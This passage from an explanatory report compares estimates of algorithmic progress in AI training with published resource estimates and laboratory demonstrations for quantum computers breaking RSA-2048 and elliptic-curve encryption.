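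Newer estimates range from well below this rate to far above it. Tests quickly become too easy, so no single test can compare old models with new ones. To solve this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a capability $C$ and each test a difficulty $D$, and assumed that the score follows an S-shaped curve in $C - D$. This let them compare models that never took the same test by linking them through other models and tests. Using 179 models and 38 tests, they estimated a rate of algorithmic progress higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

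MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress at 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It fits a line through the models that, at the time, had reached a given capability with the least training computation.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the historical gain by measuring individual improvements. They took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. Most of the changes affected efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements made the network 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, because the improvements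 overlapped.

This left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, so the team trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a weak level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating this trend to the scale of 2023 models gives an advantage of 352 times. Better balancing model size and training data contributes another factor of 3.7, and the remaining changes contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a total gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year.

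| Estimate | Period | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | Matching one image classifier |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | Known improvements, at the scale of large models |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | Initial training of language models |
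| MIRI | 2023–2025 | 16–60 times | Matching earlier models, including later stages of training |

The estimates differ partly in what they count as an algorithm. The older ones cover the initial training on large amounts of text, whereas MIRI's also includes later steps, such as training a model to reason at length. A reasoning model does more computation each time it answers, and a measure of training computation doesn't include that extra computation.

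Benchmark scores can also rise faster than ability. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, considers 16 to 26 times a year a reasonable, if perhaps slightly high, estimate of how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls. But he thinks this figure overstates algorithmic progress, because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests and test questions may leak into the training data. These objections do not apply to estimates based on initial training alone, which he expects to understate progress.

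Scale is the hardest of these problems to correct for, because it undermines the idea of a single rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain from a new algorithm as a function $f(C)$, where the new algorithm needs only $C/f(C)$ computation to match the old one running on $C$. If $f$ rises with $C$, developers who keep building larger models will measure steady algorithmic progress even when nobody invents anything. In their example, a series of ever-larger Transformers all use the same efficient design. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

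The largest networks in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the reconstruction's factor of 352 is an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope would change it considerably. The team also compared Transformers with a fairly basic LSTM, and a better-tuned one might narrow the gap. The finding that the advantage grows with scale is more secure than the factor of 352.

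### What the AI rate means for risk

The choice between these rates matters for anyone trying to restrict dangerous models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the worry that soon after the leading models can help novices develop biological weapons, novices will be able to afford to train such models. If training must first become 1,000 times cheaper, that would take a little over six years at a rate of 3 times a year, two and a half years at 16 times, and about 20 months at 60 times.

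Small developers may not benefit at these rates, however. For training runs of about $10^{16}$ operations, roughly a millionth of the 2023 scale, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold, less than hardware did. That result is reassuring about people training models from scratch on small budgets, but less so about someone who needs to match one particular capability, which is closer to what MIRI measured. Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress has favoured large models, but suggest that researchers may have found such algorithms because they were building ever-larger models. If computing power stopped growing, researchers might look for different algorithms.

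### From old records to a new problem

Optimization solvers and chess programs have long records partly because they kept improving, so their rates of improvement are probably too high to expect for a new problem. Sherry and Thompson found practically no progress on almost half the problems in their sample. They also calculated how often a faster class of algorithm replaced a slower one. An algorithm that needs $n^3$ steps had about a 1.55% chance each year of being replaced by one that needs $n^2$, or roughly 14% over a decade. The move from $n^2$ to $n$ was rarer, at 0.5% a year. Even these rates may be too high today, because discoveries of this kind have slowed since the 1970s.

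Some algorithms have not improved because they are already as fast as mathematics allows, while others may have attracted little attention. A proof that no faster method exists justifies assigning a low probability to future improvement, but a lack of attention does not, especially if AI makes it easy to try many ideas on problems that few people have studied. Nobody has proved that factoring must be hard for classical computers, so the slow growth of factoring records offers some reassurance but does not guarantee that factoring will stay hard.

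The records also differ on whether progress is smooth. Grace found fairly smooth curves from year to year, whereas Sherry and Thompson found large, infrequent jumps. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, this is partly because the smooth curve for linear solvers is an average over many problems of varying difficulty. Breaking RSA-2048 is a single problem, so the jumps are a better guide to progress on it than the smooth curves.

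Finally, part of the progress in algorithms may come from better hardware. *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that good ideas for algorithms are always plentiful and that better hardware lets researchers test more of them. Barnett (2025) makes a similar point about AI research, which needs computing power for experiments. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats this dependence as a central question for fast self-improvement, because an AI could not quickly discover algorithms that show their value only in very large training runs. If this is right, a slowdown in hardware would also reduce $d$, and a forecast that treats the two rates as independent would put the milestone too early.

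New hardware can also be of little use without new algorithms. Koch and colleagues found that none of the leading solvers used graphics processors in 2020. Some did by March 2026. But in Mittelmann's tests on 65 linear problems, the fastest of these, running on an Nvidia H100, was only about 1.2 times as fast as the best solver on an ordinary processor.

Quantum factoring is a partial exception to this dependence. Gidney and others have cut the estimated number of qubits needed without having a machine large enough to run their algorithms, so algorithmic progress can continue even if the hardware doesn't improve.

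## Published estimates of the quantum computer needed to break encryption

No quantum computer can yet run Shor's algorithm on a real encryption key, so every estimate of the size needed is a calculation. These estimates have fallen from about a billion physical qubits in 2012 to about 10,000 in the most striking claim of 2026. Part of the drop comes from better algorithms and error correction on the same kind of machine. The rest comes from assuming a different kind of machine or attacking an easier form of encryption.

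### From a circuit to a machine

An estimate starts with a circuit, the sequence of operations on logical qubits that carries out the algorithm. The resources it needs depend mainly on how many logical qubits it uses at once and how many Toffoli gates it contains. A Toffoli gate flips one bit only if two other bits are both 1. The algorithm's arithmetic needs huge numbers of these gates, and under error correction each one uses up magic states, which are specially prepared qubits that take space and time to make.

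The next step is to choose the code distance $d$, the smallest number of physical errors that can combine into a logical error without showing up in the parity checks. In the surface code, logical errors become exponentially rarer as $d$ grows, while the number of physical qubits per logical qubit grows only as $d^2$. A longer calculation has more chances for an error, so it needs a larger distance.

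A simplified version of Gidney's 2025 calculation for RSA-2048 shows how the numbers fit together:

1. The circuit needs about 1,400 logical qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, spread over about nine separate runs of 12 hours each.
2. At one round of error correction per microsecond, 12 hours contain 43 billion rounds. With up to 1,600 logical qubits, including idle workspace, a run offers about $6.9 \times 10^{13}$ chances for a logical error.
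3. If each chance has a probability of $10^{-15}$, a run finishes without a logical error 93% of the time. With one physical error per thousand operations, the surface code reaches that level at $d = 25$.
4. Each logical qubit then occupies $2(d+1)^2 = 1{,}352$ physical qubits. Storing 1,411 of them takes about 1.9 million physical qubits, and the area that performs the gates and makes the magic states adds 170,000. The total is about 2.1 million.
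5. On average the attack takes 9.2 runs of 12.07 hours, or 4.6 days. Repeating the runs that fail brings this to almost five days.

Gidney's full design stores idle qubits more densely, which lowers the total to 897,864. He rounds this up to a million and the time up to a week, to allow for inefficiencies he has not simulated.

The calculation is circular, because the 12 hours in step 2 depend on the distance chosen in step 3. Each basic operation between logical qubits takes about $d$ rounds, so a larger distance makes the run longer. Gidney guesses the duration, works through the steps and checks that the resulting duration agrees with the guess.

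Cruder calculations can be off by several times. *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) includes a deliberately oversimplified example for RSA-2048 that multiplies 4,096 logical qubits by 729 physical qubits each to get 3.0 million. The figure of 729, or $27^2$, includes only the qubits that hold data. Adding the helper qubits that perform parity checks would nearly double the total, and the example also omits the space for magic states.

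### Why the estimate fell in 2025

*Surface codes* (Fowler, Mariantoni and colleagues, 2012) estimated that factoring a number of roughly this size would take about a billion physical qubits. Gidney and Ekerå reduced the estimate to 20 million in 2019, and Gidney reduced it to under a million in 2025. All three estimates assume a flat grid of qubits with about one error per thousand operations. Over thirteen years the requirement shrank by a factor of about 1.7 a year, with a similar rate before and after 2019. In the model of two meeting curves, this is the best available value of $d$, the annual rate at which the requirement shrinks, for quantum factoring, but it comes from only three estimates.

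Gidney attributes the drop since 2019 mainly to three methods: approximate residue arithmetic, yoked surface codes and magic state cultivation.

Residue arithmetic represents a large number by its remainders after division by several small primes. With the primes 3, 5 and 7, the number 8 becomes (2, 3, 1) and 9 becomes (0, 4, 2). Multiplying the two remainders for each prime, then dividing by that prime and keeping the remainder, gives (0, 2, 2), the remainders of 72. To recover 72, one multiplies each remainder by a fixed constant, here 70, 21 and 15, and adds the results: $0 \times 70 + 2 \times 21 + 2 \times 15 = 72$. If the sum is at least 105, the product of the three primes, one subtracts 105 until the result is below 105.

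Almost all the work in Shor's algorithm is multiplying numbers as long as $N$. Gidney's circuit instead computes remainders modulo about 21,000 primes of 21 bits each, one prime at a time, so it can reuse the same small registers. It adds each remainder's contribution to a running total, keeping only the total's leading 33 bits and discarding the other two thousand or so. This approximation works because rounding errors only add up in a sum, whereas they would grow out of control in a long chain of multiplications. The result repeats only approximately, but Gidney shows that the algorithm can still extract the period from it.

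Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher introduced this approach in 2024, in a design that needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates. An ordinary computer calculates logarithms in advance, so that the quantum computer can add where it would otherwise multiply. Gidney reduced the number of Toffoli gates to 6.5 billion, partly by using tables of precomputed values to process several bits of the exponent at once. His design needs about 1,400 logical qubits, down from about 6,200 in the 2019 design.

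Yoked surface codes reduce the number of physical qubits needed for storage. Of the 1,411 logical qubits in the design, 1,280 hold the exponent and are idle most of the time. A yoke is an extra set of parity checks across many surface-code patches, and the protection it adds allows each patch to be smaller. An idle logical qubit then takes 430 physical qubits instead of 1,352, which saves about 1.2 million physical qubits in total.

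Magic state cultivation shrinks the factories that supply the Toffoli gates. The older method, distillation, combines many poor magic states into a few good ones and needs a lot of room. Cultivation grows a single good state inside one small patch and discards it if a check fails. Gidney still distils the results once, but each of his six factories covers 3 by 4 patches, down from 15 by 8 in 2019. Six factories of the old size would occupy about 970,000 physical qubits instead of 97,000.

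Without the savings from storage and cultivation, the 2025 design would need roughly 3 million qubits. By this rough estimate, the new arithmetic and the longer running time cut the requirement from 20 million qubits to 3 million, and storage and cultivation cut it further to 0.9 million.

The 2025 design uses fewer qubits than the 2019 one but takes longer to run. Multiplying qubits by hours gives 160 million qubit-hours for the 2019 design and about 107 million for the 2025 one, a reduction of only a third. The number of qubits matters more for the arrival date, because builders will reach a million qubits before they reach 20 million, and someone who wants to read an old message can usually wait a week.

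### How much further the same machine can go

Gidney writes that he sees no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing his hardware assumptions. By his figures, storing the 1,280 exponent qubits takes 550,000 physical qubits, so even a design that needed nothing else would use far more than 100,000. His view is an expert's judgement that no theorem backs. The old limit of $n$ logical qubits seemed just as firm until 2024, and Gidney quotes the cryptographers' saying that attacks always get better.

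So far, improvements under the same assumptions have reduced the number of gates but not the number of qubits. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) modifies Gidney's circuit, which uses 55% of its Toffoli gates to look up precomputed values for one prime after another. Every prime uses the same exponent bits as the address, and the number of Toffoli gates in a lookup depends on how many entries the table has, not on how long they are. One lookup can therefore fetch the values for several primes. With this and two smaller changes, the circuit needs 15% fewer Toffoli gates than the best version of Gidney's design at 1,461 logical qubits, and 46% fewer at 1,806. Sharma and Lau find that fetching values for many primes at once saves time on a surface-code machine but slows down a compact machine that uses atoms as qubits.

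Their paper also independently checks the 2025 estimate. They exactly reproduced Gidney's published count of 6,497,351,306 Toffoli gates and 1,399 logical qubits. When they simulated the circuit with stricter accounting, they found 0.8% more gates and 36 more logical qubits, mostly for carrying digits in an addition. Errors of this size hardly affect the estimate, and the larger uncertainties are in the hardware.

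### Fewer qubits on a different machine

Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Pinnacle Architecture* that fewer than 100,000 physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in a month. The team, from the Sydney start-up Iceberg Quantum, kept Gidney's error rate, his microsecond rounds and much of his algorithm, but dropped the requirement that each qubit interact only with its neighbours. This allowed them to use qLDPC codes. The tenfold reduction in qubits doesn't contradict Gidney's view of the limits, because he was writing about a flat grid.

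Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), a Google team that includes Gidney, raise the most detailed objection to the Pinnacle design in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. They point out that each qubit needs links to ten others, and that these links cannot all fit on a flat chip. They add that its error-correcting codes lack extensive simulations and efficient decoders. They think the extra links could make it harder to keep errors low, so a larger machine with simple connections may be easier to build than a smaller one with complicated connections. Google has an interest in this conclusion because it builds chips with simple connections, but the missing simulations and decoders are a real gap.

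*The Pinnacle Architecture with fixed connectivity of degree eight* (2026) partly answers the objection. With eight fixed links per qubit instead of ten, the estimate rises to 120,820 qubits, and the calculation still takes up to a month. The design's dense code stores 16 logical qubits in a block of 1,020 physical qubits, but calculating with them takes another 1,502. Each logical qubit in such a block therefore needs about 158 physical qubits, compared with 1,352 for an active qubit in Gidney's design.

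The number of qubits needed depends on a machine's speed as well as its connections, so the headline figure of 100,000 does not apply to slow machines. Machines that use atoms as qubits take around a millisecond for a round of error correction, a thousand times longer than those that use superconducting circuits. Webster and colleagues calculate that with millisecond rounds and the same error rate, a machine would need 9.5 million qubits to finish within a month, because it would have to do many more operations in parallel.

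*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Oratomic design, whose error-correcting code was found with help from a language model. The design allows for millisecond error-correction rounds and uses lasers to move atoms next to each other. One of its codes stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 physical ones, fewer than four each, not counting helper qubits. Because such dense storage makes individual logical qubits hard to work with, the machine has to transfer a few at a time into a smaller processor block, calculate there and transfer them back.

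The figure of 10,000 qubits in the paper's title is for breaking ECC-256, and the smallest machines would be very slow. The smallest design, with 9,739 qubits, would take about two and a half years to break one key at the time per Toffoli gate that Cain and colleagues give for it. A version with 11,961 qubits would take 264 days. One with about 26,000 would take 10 days according to the main text of the paper, dated 31 March 2026, although the abstract gives the time as "just a few days".

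The fastest Oratomic design for breaking RSA-2048 uses about 102,000 qubits and takes 97 days. Cain and colleagues also describe designs with 11,000 to 14,000 qubits, but by the same arithmetic, the 13,255-qubit version would take about 27 years and the 11,033-qubit version about a century, which is longer than most attackers would wait for one key.

The faster versions also depend on the least tested part of the proposal. They run up to 130 Toffoli gates at once for ECC-256 and up to 1,160 for RSA-2048, while earlier simulations had covered only about ten of the underlying operations in parallel. The faster versions also use codes that the team had not yet published. Cain and colleagues call these estimates preliminary.

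Jeff Thompson objects that anyone can shrink the machine by assuming better qubits, and he is partly right. The smallest machine for ECC-256 needs an error rate of 0.07%, slightly lower than Gidney's 0.1%, and it needs each round to take one millisecond, while recent experiments took several. Cain and colleagues reply that experimenters have demonstrated most of the ingredients separately, including an array of 6,100 trapped atoms, and that these appear compatible. Assuming that the ingredients can be combined at full scale and speed is more optimistic than assuming the lower error rate.

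The complaint applies more strongly to the cat-qubit estimate by Londe and co-authors. Their smallest machine for breaking RSA-2048 would have to go about a hundred years without a bit-flip, the type of error that the design assumes away. That is far longer than anyone has measured. They also calculate that the number of qubits multiplied by the running time has fallen by five orders of magnitude since 2010. That drop reflects changes in algorithms, error correction and assumed hardware, so it overstates the improvement from better methods alone.

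| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Main hardware assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler and colleagues, 2012 | about 1 billion | about a day | Flat grid, links to neighbours |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, microsecond rounds |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | Same as 2019 |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | under 100,000 | a month | Ten links per qubit, microsecond rounds |
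| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | about 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms, millisecond rounds, many gates in parallel |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 11,000–14,000 | decades to a century | Movable atoms, millisecond rounds |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture with fixed connectivity of degree eight*, September 2026 | 120,820 | up to a month | Eight links per qubit, microsecond rounds |
| Londe and co-authors, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits with almost no bit-flips, microsecond rounds |

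Only the first three rows show a steady decline on one kind of machine. The relevance of the others depends on which kind of hardware matures first, and the estimates for atom-based machines alone range widely. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) describes a machine with almost five times as many qubits as the 97-day Oratomic design. A trend line through the lowest estimate from each year would combine progress in mathematics with a growing willingness to assume new hardware.

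### Elliptic curves may fall first

ECC-256 keys are an eighth as long as RSA-2048 keys. They are long enough to resist ordinary computers because no known classical attack on elliptic curves works as well as the number field sieve does on factoring. Shor's algorithm works efficiently on both, and it needs a smaller circuit to break ECC-256 because the keys are shorter.

Babbush and colleagues published Google's estimate in March 2026. They report two circuits for breaking secp256k1, the curve that protects Bitcoin. One uses at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. They estimate that either circuit could run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, arranged in a flat grid with one error per thousand operations. Breaking RSA-2048 takes a similar number of logical qubits but 70 to 90 times as many gates.

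The running time depends on how fast the control system can process each measurement, since the next dependent step cannot start until it has finished. Babbush and colleagues allow 10 microseconds for this and add 50%, which gives 15 microseconds per gate. At that speed, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes and 90 million take about 23. Half of the calculation does not depend on the victim's key, so the machine could do that half in advance and would need only 9 to 12 minutes once the key appeared.

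Bitcoin takes about 10 minutes on average to record a payment, and a payment can reveal the sender's public key before then. A fast quantum computer might therefore forge a competing payment in time. A slow one could still attack keys that have been public for years. To finish an attack in 9 minutes, the computer must produce half a million magic states a second. This takes about 25,000 physical qubits if each error-correction round lasts a microsecond, a small addition to the half million qubits in the estimate, but 2.5 million if each round lasts 100 microseconds.

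Earlier estimates for ECC-256 were much higher, partly because of different trade-offs between qubits, gates and time. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) cites a 2022 estimate by Webber and colleagues of 317 million physical qubits for an attack within an hour. Babbush and colleagues compare their result with about 9 million for a light-based design by Daniel Litinski, which also assumes different hardware. Counts of logical qubits and gates can be compared without assumptions about hardware. According to *Quantum Horizon*, the best circuit in 2017 needed about 2,330 logical qubits and 230 billion Toffoli gates. Google's circuits need roughly half to two thirds as many logical qubits and about 3,000 times fewer gates.

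| Estimate for ECC-256 | Physical qubits | Running time | Main hardware assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webber and colleagues, 2022 | 317 million | 1 hour | Surface code |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | Flat grid, microsecond rounds |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | about 26,000 | 10 days | Movable atoms, millisecond rounds, many gates in parallel |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 11,961 | 264 days | Movable atoms, millisecond rounds |
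| Londe and co-authors, October 2026 | 29,588 | about 1 hour | Cat qubits with almost no bit-flips, microsecond rounds |

### Google's secret circuits

Unlike Gidney in 2025, Babbush and colleagues did not publish their circuits. They argue that detailed instructions could help attackers, but that the total computing resources an attack needs should be public so that defenders do not underestimate the threat. To make their estimate credible, they released a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing why.

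The proof concerns the most resource-intensive part of the algorithm, which adds two points on the elliptic curve. The team wrote a program that takes a circuit, checks its size and tests it on 9,000 inputs. The proof lets anyone confirm that the program accepted Google's circuit without seeing the circuit. Google could not pick inputs on which the circuit works, because the program generates them from the circuit's digital fingerprint. If the circuit gave a wrong answer for one input in a thousand, it would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing every test. Shor's algorithm can tolerate occasional errors, as long as the additions are right for most inputs.

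This is strong evidence for the size of that component, and the resources needed for the full circuit can be calculated from it in a fairly standard way. The proof does not cover the conversion from logical to physical qubits, so the figure of 500,000 depends on the same kind of hardware assumptions as Gidney's estimate for RSA.

Google's secrecy about its circuits gained little time. By June 2026, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) had openly described circuits that use about 11% fewer Toffoli gates per addition than Google's but about 20 more logical qubits. In September, *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) reported the results of an open contest in which participants used AI coding agents. One circuit from the contest uses 1,162 logical qubits and about 1.68 million gates per addition, fewer of both than Google's smallest circuit.

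The full attack now requires less computation too. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) takes as its baseline a recent design by Häner and colleagues with 1,457 logical qubits and 39.3 million Toffoli gates. At the speed Google assumes, that many gates would take about 10 minutes instead of 18. Babbush and colleagues had suggested that elliptic-curve circuits might have more room for improvement than RSA circuits because fewer people had worked on them, and the results since March support that view.

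Guang and colleagues also ask whether an attacker could use many short runs instead of one long one, since a shorter run has fewer chances to fail. Their best design uses 102 runs, each with 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million gates. The number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates in a single run falls by a factor of 3.87, but the whole attack takes 8.79 times as much computation as three runs of the baseline, which have a similar chance of success. They also prove that, for a broad class of designs, a run that is too short reveals almost nothing about the key. Within their budget, splitting the work can therefore shrink the largest run by a factor of only 1.86. The rest of the 3.87-fold reduction comes from more efficient arithmetic.

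Shorter runs are unlikely to reduce the number of physical qubits by nearly the same factor. Logical errors fall exponentially as the code distance increases, so tolerating four times as many errors reduces the required distance only slightly. Splitting the computation helps most when a machine has enough qubits but cannot keep them reliable for a full run.

These estimates do not apply to symmetric encryption, which protects the content of messages once both sides share a key. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) explains that the best quantum attack on AES-128, a standard symmetric system, needs about $2^{64}$ evaluations run one after another. Even at a microsecond each, they would take more than half a million years.

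### How to recognise a false reduction

A small number of qubits proves little by itself. A design for ECC-256 by Chevignard and colleagues needs only 1,100 logical qubits, fewer than Google's, but it also needs more than 100 billion Toffoli gates. A useful estimate has to state both numbers for a full-size key, and other people must be able to check them. Sharma and Lau could reproduce Gidney's count because he had released his code. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) turns the argument that an RSA-2048 circuit works into a proof that a computer can verify, although it does not cover hardware errors.

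Yan, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Factoring integers with sublinear resources on a superconducting quantum processor*, claimed that 372 qubits might be enough to break RSA-2048. They built on a method proposed by the mathematician Claus Schnorr rather than on Shor's algorithm. Schnorr's method collects useful relations between numbers, as the classical sieves do, but finds them by searching a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. A quantum computer was supposed to improve the search. The team factored a 48-bit number with 10 qubits and extrapolated from that result to RSA-2048.

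The extrapolation covered the number of qubits but not the running time, and the paper itself described any quantum speed-up as unclear. An ordinary computer can easily factor a 48-bit number, so factoring one showed little about larger cases. Two Google researchers, Khattar and Yosri (2023), then tested the method with a perfect optimiser in place of the quantum step. It worked for numbers of up to 70 bits but did not find enough relations at 80 bits, so better quantum hardware could not have made the claim true.

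The "JVG algorithm", named after its authors, attracted attention in March 2026 because of reports that it could break RSA-2048 with about 5,000 qubits. It follows the outline of Shor's algorithm but uses an ordinary computer for the step that takes the most computation, raising a number to many different powers. The quantum computer then only has to load the results and find the period. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out, there are exponentially many powers to calculate and load. For $N = 15$ the list is short, so the method looks efficient in small demonstrations. For RSA-2048, the list would have $2^{1280}$ entries, or about $10^{385}$, even with the shortened exponent in Gidney's design.

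## Laboratory demonstrations of quantum hardware

These estimates assume machines that nobody has built. Laboratories have tested many of the assumptions separately, mostly on devices with 100 to 500 qubits.

### Google's Willow and the error threshold

Error correction works only if the physical error rate $p$ is below a threshold $p_{thr}$. In the surface code, the logical error rate per round, $\varepsilon_d$, depends on the code distance $d$ roughly as

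$$\varepsilon_d \propto \left(\frac{p}{p_{thr}}\right)^{(d+1)/2}$$

Raising $d$ by two therefore divides the logical error rate by the suppression factor $\Lambda = p_{thr}/p$. If $\Lambda$ is below one, a bigger code raises the logical error rate, because every added qubit adds its own errors.

*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Acharya, Aghababaie-Beni and colleagues, 2024) reports a suppression factor of 2.14 on Willow, Google's 105-qubit superconducting chip. The largest code had distance 7 and used 101 qubits. It made a logical error in 0.143% of rounds and preserved information for 291 microseconds, 2.4 times as long as the best single qubit on the chip.

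A suppression factor of 2.14 is enough in principle, but a code-breaking machine would then need a very large number of physical qubits. The team calculates that one error per million rounds would take distance 27, or 1,457 physical qubits for each logical qubit. Gidney's RSA-2048 design needs about one error per $10^{15}$ rounds. At Willow's suppression factor, that would take distance 81 and about 13,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, ten times what Gidney allows for an active logical qubit. Reducing the physical error rate would help far more than adding qubits. By the formula, halving it would cut the logical error rate at distance 27 by a factor of $2^{14}$, or about 16,000.

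The formula also assumes that errors occur independently. To look for exceptions, the Google team ran a simpler code, which corrects only one type of error at a time, at distances of up to 29 on a 72-qubit chip. In 5.5 hours they saw six bursts that each disturbed about 30 neighbouring qubits, and they don't know the cause. The bursts kept the logical error rate from falling below about $10^{-10}$. If their frequency grows in proportion to the number of qubits, a million-qubit machine would have about four a second, although larger codes might survive some of them. Earlier chips had a different kind of burst about every ten seconds, which a change to the circuits' junctions largely eliminated.

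Real-time decoding was also tested on the smaller chip, at distance 5. The decoder kept up for a million rounds, which took 1.1 seconds. Its average delay was 63 microseconds, while Gidney's design allows 10 microseconds for the whole control system to react. The real-time decoder was also less accurate, with a logical error rate of 0.35% per round, compared with 0.27% when a slower decoder processed the same data afterwards.

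### Forty-eight logical qubits on Helios

The company Quantinuum uses ions (charged atoms) as qubits. *Helios* (Ransford, Allman and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that keeps 98 barium ions in a rotating storage ring and moves up to 16 at a time into zones where lasers operate on them. The machine can operate on any pair of ions, and these two-ion operations fail about 8 times in 10,000.

*Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even* (Dasu, DeCross and colleagues, February 2026) reported 48 logical qubits on Helios. Eighty ions held the data and the other 18 served as helpers. The team recorded no logical errors in two sets of five thousand runs, so the error rate was at most 4 in 100,000 per logical qubit per round, compared with 11 in 100,000 for an unprotected ion.

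The low error rate depends on discarding many runs. A code of distance 4 can correct any single error, but it detects some double errors that it can't correct, and the team discarded the runs in which it found one. About 62% of runs survived each round. At that rate, fewer than 1% would survive ten rounds, and each run in Gidney's design lasts 43 billion rounds. Fewer runs are discarded with a larger distance. With four logical qubits, going from distance 2 to distance 4 raised the share of runs that survived each round from 94.5% to 97.2%. Dasu and colleagues also ran up to 94 logical qubits at once, but in codes that can detect errors but not correct them.

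### Neutral atoms

Machines that hold uncharged atoms in laser beams have the most qubits. According to Quanta Magazine, a Harvard group ran algorithms on 280 atoms in 2023. Cain and colleagues cite a later experiment that performed all the basic error-corrected operations on up to 500 atoms, with error rates about half the threshold. Each round took several milliseconds, thousands of times longer than on Willow.

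The Caltech laboratory that built the array of 6,100 atoms has so far only trapped them as qubits, not computed with them. Another group has made 360,000 laser traps but has not yet filled them with atoms. Computing at that scale is harder than trapping because operations between atoms need intense laser light, which experimenters have delivered accurately only to regions of a few hundred atoms. Cain and colleagues point out that the laser does useful work only 0.1% of the time, so sweeping the beam across the array could in principle serve a thousand times as many atoms.

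Atoms also escape from their traps, and experimenters have shown they can replace them while the machine runs. Nobody has kept error correction going for days. The Oratomic design's 10-day attack on ECC-256 would take 864 million rounds of error correction, each lasting a millisecond. Mark Saffman, a physicist who also works for a rival company, told Quanta that he would first like to see a million rounds on 100 or 1,000 qubits. A million rounds would take about 17 minutes at the speed the design assumes.

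### Why qubit counts mislead

Willow and Helios have almost the same number of qubits but very different abilities. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, September 2026) reports the same kind of test on both. The test used random circuits of different shapes to find the largest that each machine could run reliably. A circuit's size is the number of single-qubit rotations plus twice the number of two-qubit gates. A circuit passes if its accuracy averages at least 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is pure noise.

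| Machine | Physical qubits | Qubits in the best circuit | Size of that circuit | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 105 | 6 | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM Boston | 156 | 6 | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum Helios | 98 | 16 | 1,504 | 303 |
| Helios with error correction | 98 | 4 logical | 40 | 4.9 |
| Needed for RSA-2048 in five days | – | about 1,400 logical | 250 million | 5,700 |

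IBM's chip has the most qubits of the three machines but the lowest score. Helios ran circuits seven times as large as Willow's because it has a lower error rate and its ions can interact directly, while distant qubits on a flat chip can interact only through a chain of extra operations. Willow was about 66,000 times faster than Helios. Many of the paper's authors work for Quantinuum, which has an interest in a test where its machines score best, but the test software is public.

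Adding qubits without correcting errors would achieve little. Proctor and colleagues calculate that a flat chip with one error per thousand operations could not exceed a size of about 330 without error correction, however many qubits it had.

For now, error correction makes Helios worse at this test. This is compatible with the results of Dasu and colleagues, who showed that encoding improves storage, some individual gates and the preparation of certain states, but left some operations only partly protected. Proctor and colleagues required full protection for every operation, including rotations by arbitrary angles, which consume magic states. Their test is closer to what Shor's algorithm requires. They suggest watching for the first error-corrected machine to beat every uncorrected one, which would probably take a score above 10,000. They project that 20 to 30 logical qubits made from 1,000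 to 5,000 physical ones could achieve that.

### What factoring records measure

A more obvious test is the size of the numbers that quantum computers can factor, but that has hardly grown since an IBM group factored 15 in 2001. A team reported factoring 21 in 2012, and an attempt to factor 35 failed in 2019. Gidney doesn't accept any of the claims to have factored 21 because, as far as he knows, the experimenters all simplified the circuit in ways that required knowing the answer.

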